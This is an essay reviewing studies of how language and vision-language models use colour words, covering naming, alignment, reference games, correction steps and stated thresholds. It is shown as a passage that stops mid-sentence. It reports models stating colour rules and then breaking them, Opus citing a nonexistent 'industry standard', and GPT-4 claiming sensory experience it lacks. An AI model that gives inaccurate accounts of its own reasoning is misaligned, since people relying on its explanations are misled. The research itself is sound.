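An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports how closely two models' word ratings correlated with people's. On emotion, imagery and similar features, the median correlation was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4. On sensory and motor features, it was 0.35 and 0.57. For how strongly people experience a word by seeing, the correlation was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4.

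GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, and it improved most over the earlier model on features linked to vision in people's ratings. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that images had helped. But when Marjieh and colleagues tested similarity judgments, GPT-4 improved about as much on pitch and taste as on colour, and they credited richer text. Neither comparison establishes whether images helped, because the two models differed in many other ways, and OpenAI had published little about those differences.

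These ratings are only indirect evidence of how well a model uses perceptual words. Someone can use "musty" correctly without knowing how to score it from 0 to 5 for smell. The scores also measure only how strong an experience is, not what it is like. Researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University give the example of "pasta" and "roses", which may get similar ratings for smell. A model might match people's ratings for both words and still not know that the two smell different.

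The way researchers prompt a model may also hide some of what it has learned. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave text-only models captions of pictures and asked them to imagine seeing what each caption described. They compared the models' internal states during writing with those of a vision model that was given the pictures. They scored each caption by the share of nearest neighbours that the two models had in common. If three of a caption's ten nearest captions belong to pictures that are also among the ten nearest to its own picture in the vision model, the caption scores 0.3.

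Telling a model to "see" raised its match with a vision model and lowered its match with a model trained on sounds. Telling it to "hear" did the reverse. For the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a fried rice dish, the model without either cue wrote about where the dish is popular, and the nearest captions included one about a Sri Lankan lizard species. When told to see, it described rice, omelette and toppings, and the nearest captions were about food. Adding random visual words to the captions lowered the match with the vision model, so the details had to suit the scene.

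Wang and colleagues argue that a model that gives weak sensory ratings, like those in Xu's study, may still have better representations that a different prompt would bring out. However, such a prompt only slightly improved the model's accuracy, from 64.8 to 67.1 per cent, when it answered yes-or-no questions about pictures from their captions alone.

### Swapping red with green

Even a perfect match between two distance tables would not determine which word names which colour. For example, if red is at (1, 0), yellow at (0, 1), green at (−1, 0) and blue at (0, −1) on a circle, neighbouring colours are √2 (about 1.41) apart and opposite colours are 2 apart.

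A model that used "red" for green and "green" for red would have "red" at (−1, 0) and "green" at (1, 0).

| Pair of words | Correct use | Red and green swapped |
|---|---|---|
| "red"–"yellow" | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| "yellow"–"green" | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| "green"–"blue" | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| "blue"–"red" | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| "red"–"green" | 2 | 2 |
| "yellow"–"blue" | 2 | 2 |

The model's table of distances matches people's perfectly, yet the model would choose a green scarf for a customer who wanted a red one. Of the 24 ways to assign the four words to the four points, eight produce this same table. These are the correct assignment and seven incorrect ones, which are its rotations and mirror images. Other mistakes would change the table. For example, if the model swapped "red" with "yellow", the distance between "red" and "green" would fall from 2 to 1.41.

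A related possibility is the inverted spectrum. Locke suggested in his *Essay* that a violet might produce in one person's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. These two people use colour words alike, so no request would reveal that their experiences differ. The model in the example has its words attached to the wrong colours, which a single request for a red scarf would reveal. Both cases assume that colours can change places without disturbing the relations among them.

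### What an uneven colour space adds

Real colours aren't spaced evenly around a circle. The most vivid yellow, for example, is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so swapping the two can't produce an exact mirror image. The standard conversion to CIELAB gives these distances between the pure red, yellow, green and blue of a computer screen.

| Pair | On the even circle | In CIELAB |
|---|---|---|
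| red–yellow | 1.41 | 114 |
| yellow–green | 1.41 | 66 |
| green–blue | 1.41 | 259 |
| blue–red | 1.41 | 176 |
| red–green | 2 | 171 |
| yellow–blue | 2 | 235 |

CIELAB is less reliable for differences this large, but the distances are clearly uneven. A model that swapped "red" with "green" would put "red" 66 units from "yellow" instead of 114, so a researcher could detect the swap from the distances alone.

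A researcher who looked only at the correlation might still miss the swap. In this example, the swap lowers the correlation between the two tables from 1 to 0.65, which many studies would report as good agreement with people. With more colours in the table, swapping only two words would usually lower the correlation less. So even though colour space is lopsided, the correlations in this field are compatible with some quite serious mistakes about individual words.

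Researchers can also remove the names from both tables and see whether the distances are enough to pair up the colours. *Is my "red" your "red"?* points out that the usual methods assume that two people's experiences of the same colour correspond, which rules out from the start the possibility that one person's "red" is another's "blue". The alternative is called unsupervised alignment. Let *D*ᵢⱼ be the distance between colours *i* and *j* in one table and *D*′ₖₗ the distance between colours *k* and *l* in the other. A program looks for the matching Γ that makes

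Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

as small as possible, where Γᵢₖ is how much of colour *i* it assigns to colour *k* and the sum runs over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. On the even circle, eight matchings would do equally well and the program could not choose among them.

Kawakita reports that the similarity judgments of people with typical colour vision aligned correctly with one another, red with red and blue with blue. The judgments of colour-blind people did not align with those of people with typical vision. The alignment among people with typical vision counts against the idea that one typical viewer's colours could be a rearrangement of another's with all the same relations. It doesn't rule out that two experiences could have the same relations to everything else and still feel different.

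*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, 2023) applied the method to language models. According to blu3mo's summary on a personal website, GPT-4's similarity structure for 93 colours was the closest to that of people with typical colour vision, with 91.4 per cent of the colours matched. If the figure is right, GPT-4's structure was lopsided in much the same way as people's.

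That result lends some support to Søgaard's suggestion that colour words get their reference through a model's internal map, because the map would fit human colour space in only one good way. But the program used both tables to find the fit, and a model with only its own table has nothing to align it with. The fit also doesn't show how the model applies words like "red". The next step is to show the model some colours and ask it to name them.

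### Putting names to colours

Marjieh and colleagues asked 103 native speakers of English and 51 of Russian to name each of 330 standard colour chips, choosing from a list of 15 names. They gave the models the same task in both languages, with hex codes in place of the chips. They scored the answers with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often two speakers agree on whether a pair of chips has the same name. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

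GPT-4 scored 0.59 in English and 0.54 in Russian, well above GPT-3's 0.39 and 0.35. An earlier laboratory study of English speakers scored about 0.73 against the same English data, so GPT-4 matched people less closely than one group of people matched another. For example, "turquoise" was GPT-4's usual name for 46 chips, compared with 15 for people.

This index also doesn't depend on which name each group of chips gets, so a model that swapped "red" and "green" throughout would score the same. The Russian answers are better evidence that GPT-4 had the right names. Russian speakers use *sinij* for darker blues and *goluboj* for lighter ones. GPT-4 did too, though it used *goluboj* for more chips than people did and *sinij* for fewer. The hex codes were the same in both languages, so the difference between its answers in the two languages must have come from what the model had learned about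 each language's colour words.

Vision-language models can take images of the chips as input. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, six of these models named between 83 and 100 per cent of the chips correctly when the test included only 111 vivid, typical colours. On all 330 chips, with answers scored against two computer models of human colour naming, they got between 64 and 83 per cent right. Many of the extra chips are dull or lie between two colours, where people also disagree, so some speakers may accept some of the answers marked wrong.

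The models also differed in how consistently they used colour names. When researchers showed each of 957 colours 100 times, GLM4.1V had 24 names that it gave to at least one colour all 100 times. JanusPro and Qwen2.5 had only two each. It would be hard to find a single rule followed by a model that alternates between "light blue" and "sky blue", even though alternating isn't a mistake.

Colour words also have associations beyond the colours of particular things. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, asked GPT-4 how strongly it associated concepts with each of 71 colours. In a preprint with the same title, Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024) describe a first experiment with 70 concepts, from "banana" to "justice", and ratings from 720 people. The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and people's averaged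 0.67, while the ratings from two halves of the human group correlated at 0.93.

Scores for individual concepts varied widely around the average, from 0.08 to 0.93. GPT-4 came close to human agreement on "lion" and fell well short on "boat". It generally did better when people strongly linked a concept with a few particular colours, as one would expect if it had learned those links from text. In the published version, people could interpret charts coloured using GPT-4's ratings, and these colours sometimes worked better than those based on human ratings.

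GPT-4 again received the colours as hex codes, which may explain how it could learn such things from text. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that web pages contain codes for the exact colours they display, often close to words about what is on the page. A page about lemons might include the code for the yellow in its picture. Such pages give a text-only model a link between words and precise shades that ordinary prose lacks, although a hex code is still just another symbol to anyone who has never seen the colour it produces on a screen.

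### The blue apple

In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) tested associations between words and actual colours, using a party game board with 480 coloured cells. They asked 325 people to choose the cell that best fitted each of a set of words drawn from a list of 100. They ran the same task on 162 CLIP-type models, which learn from captioned images and don't converse. Each model turns the word and every cell into lists of numbers and picks the cell whose list is most similar to the word's.

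People usually chose a red cell for "apple", but the models most often chose a cell that the researchers' map of the board labels blue. The models also tended to choose green for "sand" and "wheat" and pink for "ruby", although they agreed with people on "banana", "pumpkin" and "pig".

The models probably chose a blue cell for "apple" because they treated it as a word with no colour, not because they took apples to be blue. The cell lies in the blue region but is the greyest on the board, and it was the models' most common choice for "toad", "axolotl" and "rage". Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also tried numbers, function words and nonsense such as "Glimborp", and about a quarter of the models chose this cell for most of them. Treating "apple" this way is still a failure, because apples have a well-known colour.

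The same test casts doubt on some correct answers. Other models defaulted to a strong colour when given nonsense words. A model that defaults to blue will get "winter" right even if it has learned nothing about winter. Tests that count only correct answers can't distinguish this default from knowledge of the word, so the nonsense words are useful.

People also vary in the colours they choose, and judged against that variation, some models did very well with concrete things. For minerals, the MobileCLIP family of models chose a colour outside the normal human range only about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for individual people. But this measure favours a model that always picks the most typical colour over a person who gives an unusual but reasonable answer. When the researchers compared each model's five best choices with the spread of human choices, all the families did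 much worse.

### Finding a colour in context

The right word for a colour often depends on what else is in view. In a colour reference game, a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it out. Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners in Simple Reference Resolution*, gave about eight vision-language models the pictures and transcripts from games that people had played. Random guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time.

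| Listener | Three plain colours | Three colours, close together | Three grids of nine colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.0% | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| Best model (Qwen2-VL, largest version) | 87.5% | 80.3% | 66.5% |

The best model was nearly as good as people at working out which plain colour a speaker meant, even when the colours were hard to tell apart. In one round, the speaker said "orange", which could apply to two of the patches, but a person would have called one of them "red". The human listener and the best model chose the right patch, while every version of LLaVA, a weaker model, chose wrongly. To choose correctly, a listener has to recognise orange and also consider what else the speaker could have said.

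The grids were much harder for every model, but colour was only part of the difficulty. When a speaker mentioned the right-hand column of a grid, models tended to choose the grid on the right. Such mistakes are weak evidence about whether a model understands "purple". The human listeners could also ask questions during the game, while the models only read the transcript afterwards. Junker and colleagues tested only models they could run themselves, so current leading models may well do better.

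### How much is "much more red"?

People also use colour words to ask for changes, as when a client tells a designer to make a wall "a bit more red". *ColorRef* (Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues, 2026) turns such requests into a game. A model guesses a colour from a description such as "southern lime green", a program given the intended colour replies with a correction such as "make it darker and more green", and the model guesses again.

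Across 1,000 descriptions, the average distance between the guessed and intended colours fell from 42 to 22 CIELAB units after three corrections. Only 38 of the final guesses came within five units. The intended colours came from a website where people invent names for colours, so a first guess far from somebody's idea of "dreamy kiss" isn't necessarily wrong. Responses to the corrections are a fairer test, because it is clear in which direction the colour should change.

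Loyola and colleagues then gave models a starting colour and a single instruction. Qwen3-14B nearly always changed the colour in the right direction, and changed it most for "much", less for "somewhat" and least for "a little". By those two standards it used the words correctly. But its typical steps towards red were about 1 unit for "a little", 7 for "somewhat" and 76 for "much". If a colour needed to be 24 units redder, "much more red" would overshoot by about 52 units, leaving the colour further from the target than when it started, and "somewhat more red" would leave it about 17 units short.

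A step of 76 units is larger than the distance between a screen's pure yellow and its pure green. That seems far too large for an ordinary request, but the researchers didn't give people the same instructions, so we don't know from this study how large a step a person would make.

The researchers worked around the problem by measuring how far each model moved for each phrase, then having the program choose the phrase whose typical step was closest to what was needed. Compared with choosing phrases by a fixed rule, this roughly halved the average error after one correction, from 12.4 to 6.9 units for Qwen3-14B. A designer could learn in the same way to say "somewhat" to this model when she meant "much". If a human assistant required this, she would probably think he knew what "red" meant but had an odd idea of what "much" meant.

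## Stated rules for colour words and the answers that break them

A designer who wants to know how a model uses "much more red" could ask it, but the answer would help only if it matched the model's actual use. Nemitz and colleagues tested this for colour names by asking five vision-language models and 173 people how much of an object must have a colour before they would call it that colour, then comparing these stated rules with the names they gave to partly coloured drawings. They concluded that people follow their rules and models don't. The evidence that models break their rules is fairly good, but the evidence that people follow theirs depends on replacing the rule people stated with a different one.

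### Apples with a tenth of their red

The researchers collected black-and-white outline drawings of 220 objects and used a program to colour a chosen share of each one. In a photograph of a strawberry, shadows and highlights make it hard to say exactly how much of the fruit is red. The program left the black outlines alone and filled in small square patches, in random order, until it reached the intended share of the remaining pixels. There were 13 levels, from 0 to 100 per cent, and each level kept all the coloured patches from the level below.

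There were three kinds of drawing.

- **Familiar objects in their usual colour**, such as a red strawberry. OpenAI's GPT-4o looked at each outline and named the colours that the object was likely to have.
- **Familiar objects in an unlikely colour**, such as a blue strawberry.
- **Plain shapes**, such as circles and triangles, which have no usual colour. The program coloured each of 25 shapes in nine different colours.

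Strawberries have a strong colour prior because people and models have learned that they are red, whereas circles have no typical colour. If this prior interferes with following a stated rule, people and models should break the rule more often for strawberries than for circles.

The human participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. For each drawing, they chose the object's colour from three options and rated their certainty out of 10. They also used a slider to set the percentage of coloured pixels they would require. One group set the slider before seeing the drawings and the other afterwards.

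The models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.5-9B, which is much smaller than the leading models. The researchers varied the question order for them too. In some runs, a model stated its rule and named the colour in a single reply. In others, it stated a rule with the drawing in view and named the colour in its next reply, named the colour before stating a rule, or stated a rule before seeing any drawing.

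### Scoring an answer by hand

An answer passes if the speaker names the colour and the coloured share, *Y*, is at least the stated threshold, *X*, or if the speaker doesn't name the colour and *Y* is below *X*. Nemitz and colleagues report faithfulness as the percentage of answers that pass.

The researchers print four runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 looked at the same apple, which was 10 per cent red and 90 per cent white.

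| Order of the questions | Stated threshold | Answer | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and colour in one reply | 30% | Red | No |
| Rule while looking at the apple, then colour | 30% | Red | No |
| Colour, then rule | 75% | White | Yes |
| Rule before seeing the apple, then colour | 65% | White | Yes |

In the top row, *X* is 30 and *Y* is 10. Since 10 is less than 30, the rule doesn't allow "red", and the answer fails. Opus might have misjudged the apple in that run, but this can't explain the failure in the next row, where it put the red at 15 to 25 per cent, described the apple as "predominantly white", and called it red anyway.

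The same check applies to people. Suppose a participant sets the slider at 60 per cent, the average for people who gave their rule first, and then calls a strawberry red when 40 per cent of it is coloured. This answer also breaks the participant's rule, because 40 is less than 60.

Opus also gave thresholds between 30 and 75 per cent for one apple, so a model can change its stated rule as well as break it. To measure how consistent a model's rule is, the researchers plotted its average stated threshold against the share of the drawing that was coloured, and fitted a straight line. A fixed rule would produce a slope of 0. For familiar objects in their usual colour, the slope was 0.03 for GPT-5, 0.04 for GPT-5-mini, 0.13 for Opus, 0.19 for Haiku and 0.28 for Qwen. Qwen's threshold would rise by about 28 percentage points between a blank strawberry and a fully red one.

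The lines were necessarily flat when models stated their rule before seeing the drawing, because the drawing couldn't yet have influenced the rule. Nemitz and colleagues conclude that models make up a rule in response to the drawing rather than retrieve one they already have. This seems right, at least for the models with steep slopes. But each person set the slider only once, so we can't tell from this study whether people's thresholds would drift in the same way if they had to state one for every drawing.

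A model's answers can break its stated rule even when that rule is steady. GPT-5-mini's threshold hardly moved, but its answers often broke the rule. Opus's threshold moved about three times as much, yet its answers were the most faithful to its rule of the five models.

### Where the models broke their rules

Nemitz and colleagues emphasise that GPT-5-mini broke its stated rule in nearly 60 per cent of cases on objects with strong colour priors. This figure probably describes the hardest part of the range, not the whole set of drawings. Nearly any rule would count a completely red strawberry as red and a blank one as not red, and all the models followed their rules close to 100 per cent of the time at both ends. They did worst when between 20 and 50 per cent of the drawing was coloured, where GPT-5-mini followed its rule only about 40 per cent of the time. If a model broke its rule 60 per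 cent of the time at five of the 13 levels of colouring and never at the other eight, it would break it in about 23 per cent of all cases.

Another measure in the study gave a similar result. The researchers compared the probability that a model would name the colour with the probability its rule required, which is 0 per cent below the threshold and 100 per cent above it. The average differences, in percentage points, were as follows.

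| Model | Usual colour | Unlikely colour | Plain shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 | 21.7 | 14.9 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 33.2 | 31.1 | 23.4 |

Every model did worst on familiar objects in their usual colour and best on plain shapes. The models named the colour at levels far below the threshold they had given, and their errors didn't cluster around that threshold, as they would if the models had only got close cases wrong.

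Nemitz and colleagues also report much larger gaps in faithfulness between familiar objects and shapes: 25 to 32 points for four of the models, and 5 points for Opus. These gaps come from an analysis meant to rule out the possibility that extra lines in the drawings of objects confused the models. Before any colouring, lines and other marks took up about 34 per cent of the pixels in those drawings but only 14 per cent in the shapes. So the researchers multiplied the share coloured by the share of marks, and compared objects with shapes that had the same product.

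As described, this correction compares lightly coloured objects with much more fully coloured shapes, which is a problem because faithfulness depends heavily on how much of a drawing is coloured. For a typical object at 20 per cent coverage, the product is 0.20 × 0.34, or about 0.07, and a typical shape doesn't reach 0.07 until nearly half of it is coloured. People showed a gap of only 2 points in the same analysis, but that is reassuring only if their scores varied with coverage as much as the models' scores did. The gaps in the table above, which run from about 2 points for Opus to 13 for GPT-5-mini and Haiku, are probably a safer guide.

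Comparing red strawberries with blue ones is a cleaner test of colour priors, because the two sets of drawings had almost the same amount of line work. The usual colour added 5 to 8 points of error for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Haiku, 2 points for Qwen and less than 1 for Opus. This looks like what a colour prior would produce. The model already associates strawberries with red, so it labels a drawing red when there is less red in it.

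The prior is a less likely explanation for the rest of the gap. Most of the models also broke their rules more often for blue strawberries than for plain shapes, again by naming the colour too readily. Nemitz and colleagues suggest that once a model recognises the object, its usual colour competes with both the picture and the stated rule. But competition from red should make a model less likely to call a strawberry blue. The model may instead treat the white part of the strawberry as paper that hasn't been coloured in yet, which leaves blue as the only information about the strawberry's colour. A circle is different because a white circle is an ordinary thing to draw. An experimenter could test this explanation by printing the drawings on yellow paper and painting the rest of the strawberry white.

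Nobody seems to have replicated the study or published a reply to it, but there is related evidence that models' prior knowledge overrides what is in a picture. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on well-known visual illusions. Models often answer correctly about the original picture, then repeat that answer for a version altered so that the answer should change, even though people see the change at once. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, 2026) reports that models' accuracy on a counting task nearly doubled when the researchers removed the backgrounds, which had been prompting biased answers. These results make it more plausible that colour priors affect the answers, but neither involves a rule that the model itself has stated, and neither shows whether people would keep to a rule better than models do.

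### Whether the models could see how much was red

Someone who sincerely tries to follow a rule can still break it by misjudging the drawing. To check for this, the researchers asked each model what percentage of each drawing's pixels had the colour. Opus and GPT-5-mini gave estimates close to the true percentages, while GPT-5, Haiku and Qwen tended to overestimate.

In the abstract given in *COLM.2026* (2026), papers.cool's list of papers for the Conference on Language Modeling, Nemitz and colleagues call the models "excellent estimators of color coverage", but that describes only two of the five. In a revised abstract, they say only that models can estimate coverage accurately. Estimation errors could partly explain why the other three break their stated rules, as the researchers suggest for people. A model that estimates 30 per cent coverage as 50 will break a 50 per cent rule even if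 it applies the rule correctly to its own estimate.

GPT-5-mini is therefore the most informative case, because it could judge how much of a drawing was red and its threshold was steady, yet it still called things red well below that threshold. However, a model that estimates well when asked to may not do so during another task. In one of the four runs with the apple, Opus put the red at 30 to 40 per cent, when the true figure was 10.

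### Whether people keep to their own thresholds

People broke their stated rules too. On average they named the colour at a much lower level than their rules required, whichever question came first. The table compares these levels with those we would expect if people had followed their rules but overestimated how much of each drawing was coloured. Nemitz and colleagues cite a 2004 finding by Hock Chan and Yue Wang that people overestimate by 10 to 20 per cent. This could mean 10 to 20 percentage points or 10 to 20 per cent of the true share, so the table includes both.

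| | Rule stated first | Rule stated last |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated threshold | 60% | 52% |
| Level at which people actually switched | about 33% | about 26% |
| Expected level if people add 10–20 points | 40–50% | 32–42% |
| Expected level if people inflate by 10–20 per cent | 50–55% | 43–47% |

Judged by the thresholds they stated, people's faithfulness fell to about 30 per cent in the middle of the range. That is lower than GPT-5-mini's lowest point, and only Qwen did clearly worse. The averages would lead us to expect roughly this result, because most people will already have switched to naming the colour when a drawing is 40 or 50 per cent coloured, even though the thresholds they stated are higher.

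The researchers still describe people as faithful, because faithfulness stays above 80 per cent when measured against a threshold inferred from people's own answers. For example, the participant who set the slider at 60 said that a strawberry at 40 per cent was red. That answer breaks her stated rule, but it fits a threshold of 33, the level at which people in her group typically switched.

A high score of this kind shows that people answered consistently, naming the colour above a certain level and not below it. Most of the exceptions were near that level, where people also said they were least certain. But the score can't show that they followed their stated rule, because a threshold inferred from someone's answers will fit any consistent set of answers. A model that stated a threshold of 50 per cent but called everything red from 15 per cent upwards would score 100 per cent on this measure.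 The models' headline scores use their stated thresholds, so they can't fairly be compared with the 80 per cent.

The table shows that the overestimation Chan and Wang found is too small to rescue the conclusion about people. A larger bias could rescue it, because the argument from conflict makes an exception for speakers who misjudge what is in front of them. Someone who sees a 33 per cent strawberry as 60 per cent red has followed her rule as well as she could. But the bias covers at most about three-quarters of the gap between the stated threshold and the actual one on the more generous reading, and not much more than a third on the other. To explain the whole gap, people would have to see nearly twice as much colour as there was.

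The other study that Nemitz and colleagues cite for this bias, *Overestimation of variability in ensembles of color value and size* (Warden, Witt and colleagues, 2025), measured how much people think things differ from one another. Students saw nine circles one after another, all of the same colour but in slightly different shades, and then chose which of two other sets of circles varied by a similar amount. They tended to overestimate how much the shades had varied, and further experiments found the same for circles of different sizes. The study doesn't show how much of a strawberry people think is red.

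People may still overestimate more in these drawings than in Chan and Wang's displays, because the colour is scattered in patches and black lines break up the white. Asking participants how much of each drawing is coloured, as the researchers asked the models, would test this directly. If people whose stated rule is 60 per cent see a one-third red strawberry as 60 per cent red, they are faithful to their rule and the paper's title is right.

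There is some evidence that people tried to follow their rules. Those who stated a threshold first were less willing to name the colour at every level from 5 to 50 per cent, so having a rule in mind seems to have made them stricter. The question about percentages may just have made them more cautious, but even then it affected how they used the word. The people who set the slider last had just judged a whole series of drawings, yet the threshold they gave was still twice the level at which they had been switching. Either they had seen the drawings as far more coloured than they were, or they didn't know at what level they had been switching.

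People switched at about the same level for strawberries, blue strawberries and circles, while most of the models were noticeably less faithful when they recognised the object. This difference doesn't depend on any of the above. Opus came close to people. Larger models were generally more faithful than smaller ones, so the difference may shrink further in newer models.

### Whether anyone calls an apple red by percentage

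The slider question makes sense only if an apple becomes red at some percentage. If people don't use "red apple" that way, then a person or model that gives a number has made it up because the experimenter asked for one. We shouldn't be surprised when that number fails to predict what they say.

The participants didn't share a rule. Among people who saw the same drawings, agreement between thresholds was close to chance (0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement). Nemitz and colleagues reply that a threshold is a personal criterion, so people have no reason to converge on one. That is fair, but it also suggests that knowing a threshold isn't part of knowing what "red" means, since these people could presumably still agree on which apples are red.

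When Opus settled on 75 per cent, it called this the "industry standard for color detection". The US apple industry does have a colour standard, but it uses different figures. According to the eCFR's *Color requirements*, a Red Delicious needs a good red over 66 per cent of its surface for the top grade, 40 per cent for the next and 25 per cent for the one below. For a McIntosh the figures are 50, 33 and 25 per cent, and most varieties have no colour requirement.

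Even this rule depends on more than area. An apple in a lighter red can still get the grade if it has enough extra colour to look as good as one that meets the minimum, and faded brown stripes don't count. The government also sells plates that show which shades qualify, so graders need colour samples, much like Wittgenstein's shopkeeper, as well as percentages. The rule decides an apple's grade, not whether it is red. A Red Delicious with red over a fifth of its skin would miss all three grades, but a shopper might still call it a red apple to distinguish it from a Granny Smith.

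Whether people call an apple red also depends on what else is in the bowl. People say "red apple" because apples also come in green and yellow, and *Beyond typicality* (2024) notes that speakers mention colour more often for things that vary in colour. An apple that is one-third red is the red one among green apples, but not among apples that are red all over. The level at which someone would switch therefore changes with the alternatives, and a slider cannot record that.

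The drawings are also unlike the things people usually describe. A real apple that is 30 per cent red tends to have a blush on one side, whereas the drawings had red squares scattered over a white background. Speakers have little practice in naming the colour of such patterns, and may have defaulted to naming whatever colour was there.

This makes it easier to excuse a person or model that misstates its own threshold, because no single number would have been right. The excuse is weaker for Opus in the run where it gave 30 per cent as its rule, estimated that the apple was at most 25 per cent red, and still called it red. Opus could have said that the rule was rough, or that people call an apple red because of its variety. A person reasoning aloud this way would probably notice the contradiction, or at least accept it once someone pointed it out. The study didn't test whether the models would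 do the same.

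## Definitions and explanations compared with use

People rarely have to state what percentage of an apple must be red for it to be called red, so breaking such a rule may not count heavily against a speaker's understanding of the word. People define words and explain why they used them much more often, so a mismatch between these self-explanations and a model's use counts more against its understanding. Researchers have found mismatches in both directions. GPT-3.5 gave consistent answers about which colour suits a word but often explained colour metaphors badly, while several later models defined concepts correctly and then misapplied them.

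### The colour of "gricker"

In a 2025 paper in *Cognitive Science*, Ethan Nadler, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues compared people with GPT-3.5, a text-only model, to find out whether language alone can teach someone what colour metaphors mean. They asked which of 12 colours best fitted each of a set of words. According to Stanford University's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025), the words included emotions, academic subjects, the numbers from one to five, and made-up words such as "gricker" and "smeex". More than 500 men with normal colour vision and more than 150 colour-blind men took part, and the researchers put each question to the model over 100 times. They recruited only men because colour blindness is more common among men and because men and women may perceive colours differently.

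Most of these words have no standard colour, but people still agreed more than chance would predict. For any given word, about 20 to 40 per cent of them chose the same colour. If everyone had picked at random from the 12 colours, the most popular colour in a group of 150 would usually have received only about 12 per cent of the answers. People most often chose blue for "math" and grey for "gricker".

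GPT-3.5 also chose blue for "math", more consistently than people did, and overwhelmingly chose green for "gricker". Guilbeault found its consistency astonishing. But running one model 100 times is more like asking one person the same question 100 times than polling 100 people, so we should expect its answers to vary less.

The disagreement about "gricker" may have little to do with experience of colour. "Grey" and "green" also begin with "gr", so people and the model may have used the same clue and chosen different colours. Guilbeault gives a similar example in the AIhub interview *Statistical or embodied?* (2026). The invented word "glicker" resembles "glint", "gleam" and "glimmer", so a model could connect it with bright light from spelling alone.

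### Pink parties and burgundy meetings

The researchers also asked people and GPT-3.5 which colour was the opposite of a given word. People most often chose pink as the opposite of "math", and GPT-3.5 most often chose purple. Guilbeault calls the model's answers to such questions "often nonsensical", and thinks people do well because they understand what an opposite colour would be.

Purple does seem a poor choice for a speaker who matches "math" with blue, because purple is next to blue on the colour wheel, but pink isn't opposite blue either. People may have been thinking of the custom of blue for boys and pink for girls, which a model could learn from text. If so, GPT-3.5 failed to use an association that was probably in its training text, and we can learn little from that failure about what it missed by never seeing colours.

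Each group also interpreted colour metaphors and explained its reasoning. The model explained "it was a very pink party" well, saying that pink is often associated with happiness, love and kindness, so the party was "filled with positive emotions and good vibes" (McNulty, 2025, *Can ChatGPT actually “see” red?*).

The model had more trouble with metaphors such as "the meeting made him burgundy". A person might reason that burgundy is a dark red and that faces redden with anger, so the man was probably furious. Both facts are common in writing, so a text-only model could in principle have reasoned the same way. It may have had difficulty combining familiar facts in an unfamiliar case.

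GPT-3.5 often explained its choices by mentioning emotions and culture, but it cited bodily or sensory experience less often than people did. In a summary for the Cognitive Science Society's *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds*, the researchers write that language models didn't "think" about the patterns in the embodied way humans do.

For a text-only model, however, a reason based on its own sensory experience would be false. If GPT-3.5 had explained its choice of green by saying that "gricker" reminded it of walking on wet grass, the explanation would have sounded more human but been less faithful. GPT-4 made this kind of mistake when it used the phrase "most I've seen" to explain an answer about instruction manuals. Counting sensory reasons therefore measures how closely a model's explanations resemble people's, not whether they are accurate.

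### What colour-blind people and painters add

Colour-blind men chose colours much like those chosen by men with normal vision, and both groups' choices differed considerably from GPT-3.5's. McNulty notes that the similarity between the men contradicted the researchers' hypothesis. The researchers have since emphasised different lessons from this result. In their summary for the Cognitive Science Society, they suggest that seeing colour isn't strictly necessary for understanding colour language. In the AIhub interview, Guilbeault argues that if colour-blind people relied only on statistical patterns in language, their answers should have been closer to the model's.

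Both could be right if some other kind of experience helps. Guilbeault points out that colour-blind people have emotions and hear sounds, and that most people shown a spiky shape and a round one agree on which is "kiki" and which is "bobo". He thinks colour-blind people can reason about colours in a similar way.

Colour-blind people differ from GPT-3.5 in too many ways for the comparison to show how much any of this matters. Many of them see some colours, and all of them have spent years talking with people who see more. Studying people born blind would be a better test of what someone can learn without colour vision. Their judgements of which colours are alike vary more than sighted people's.

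Painters interpreted unfamiliar colour metaphors better than the other groups did, and their explanations referred to perception the most. The researchers conclude that working with colour enriches what colour words mean to a person. That is plausible, but painters presumably also read and talk about colour more than most people. A comparison with art critics who have never painted would help separate the effect of handling colours from that of discussing them.

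GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. Mukherjee and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings of how strongly colours go with concepts correlated strongly with people's, so newer models may have more humanlike associations than GPT-3.5 did. The finding doesn't show whether they would also explain the burgundy meeting better. Guilbeault told Stanford University that training on images, video or sensor data might help, but he doubted that more text would.

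### Why a correct definition is usually enough for a person

Mancoridis and colleagues found models that explained concepts well but used them badly. They think that if a pupil defines a haiku correctly, a teacher can trust the pupil to recognise one, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways and each would show up in the definition.

Let *X* be the set of all texts that bear on a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that labels each text in *X* as a valid definition or example (1) or not (0). One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. Let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that people might have, consisting of *f*\* and the usual mistakes. A keystone is a smallest set of texts *S* such that any interpretation in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on every text in *S* is *f*\* itself.

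Suppose, for example, that the only mistake people make about haikus is to think that the lines have five, eight and five syllables.

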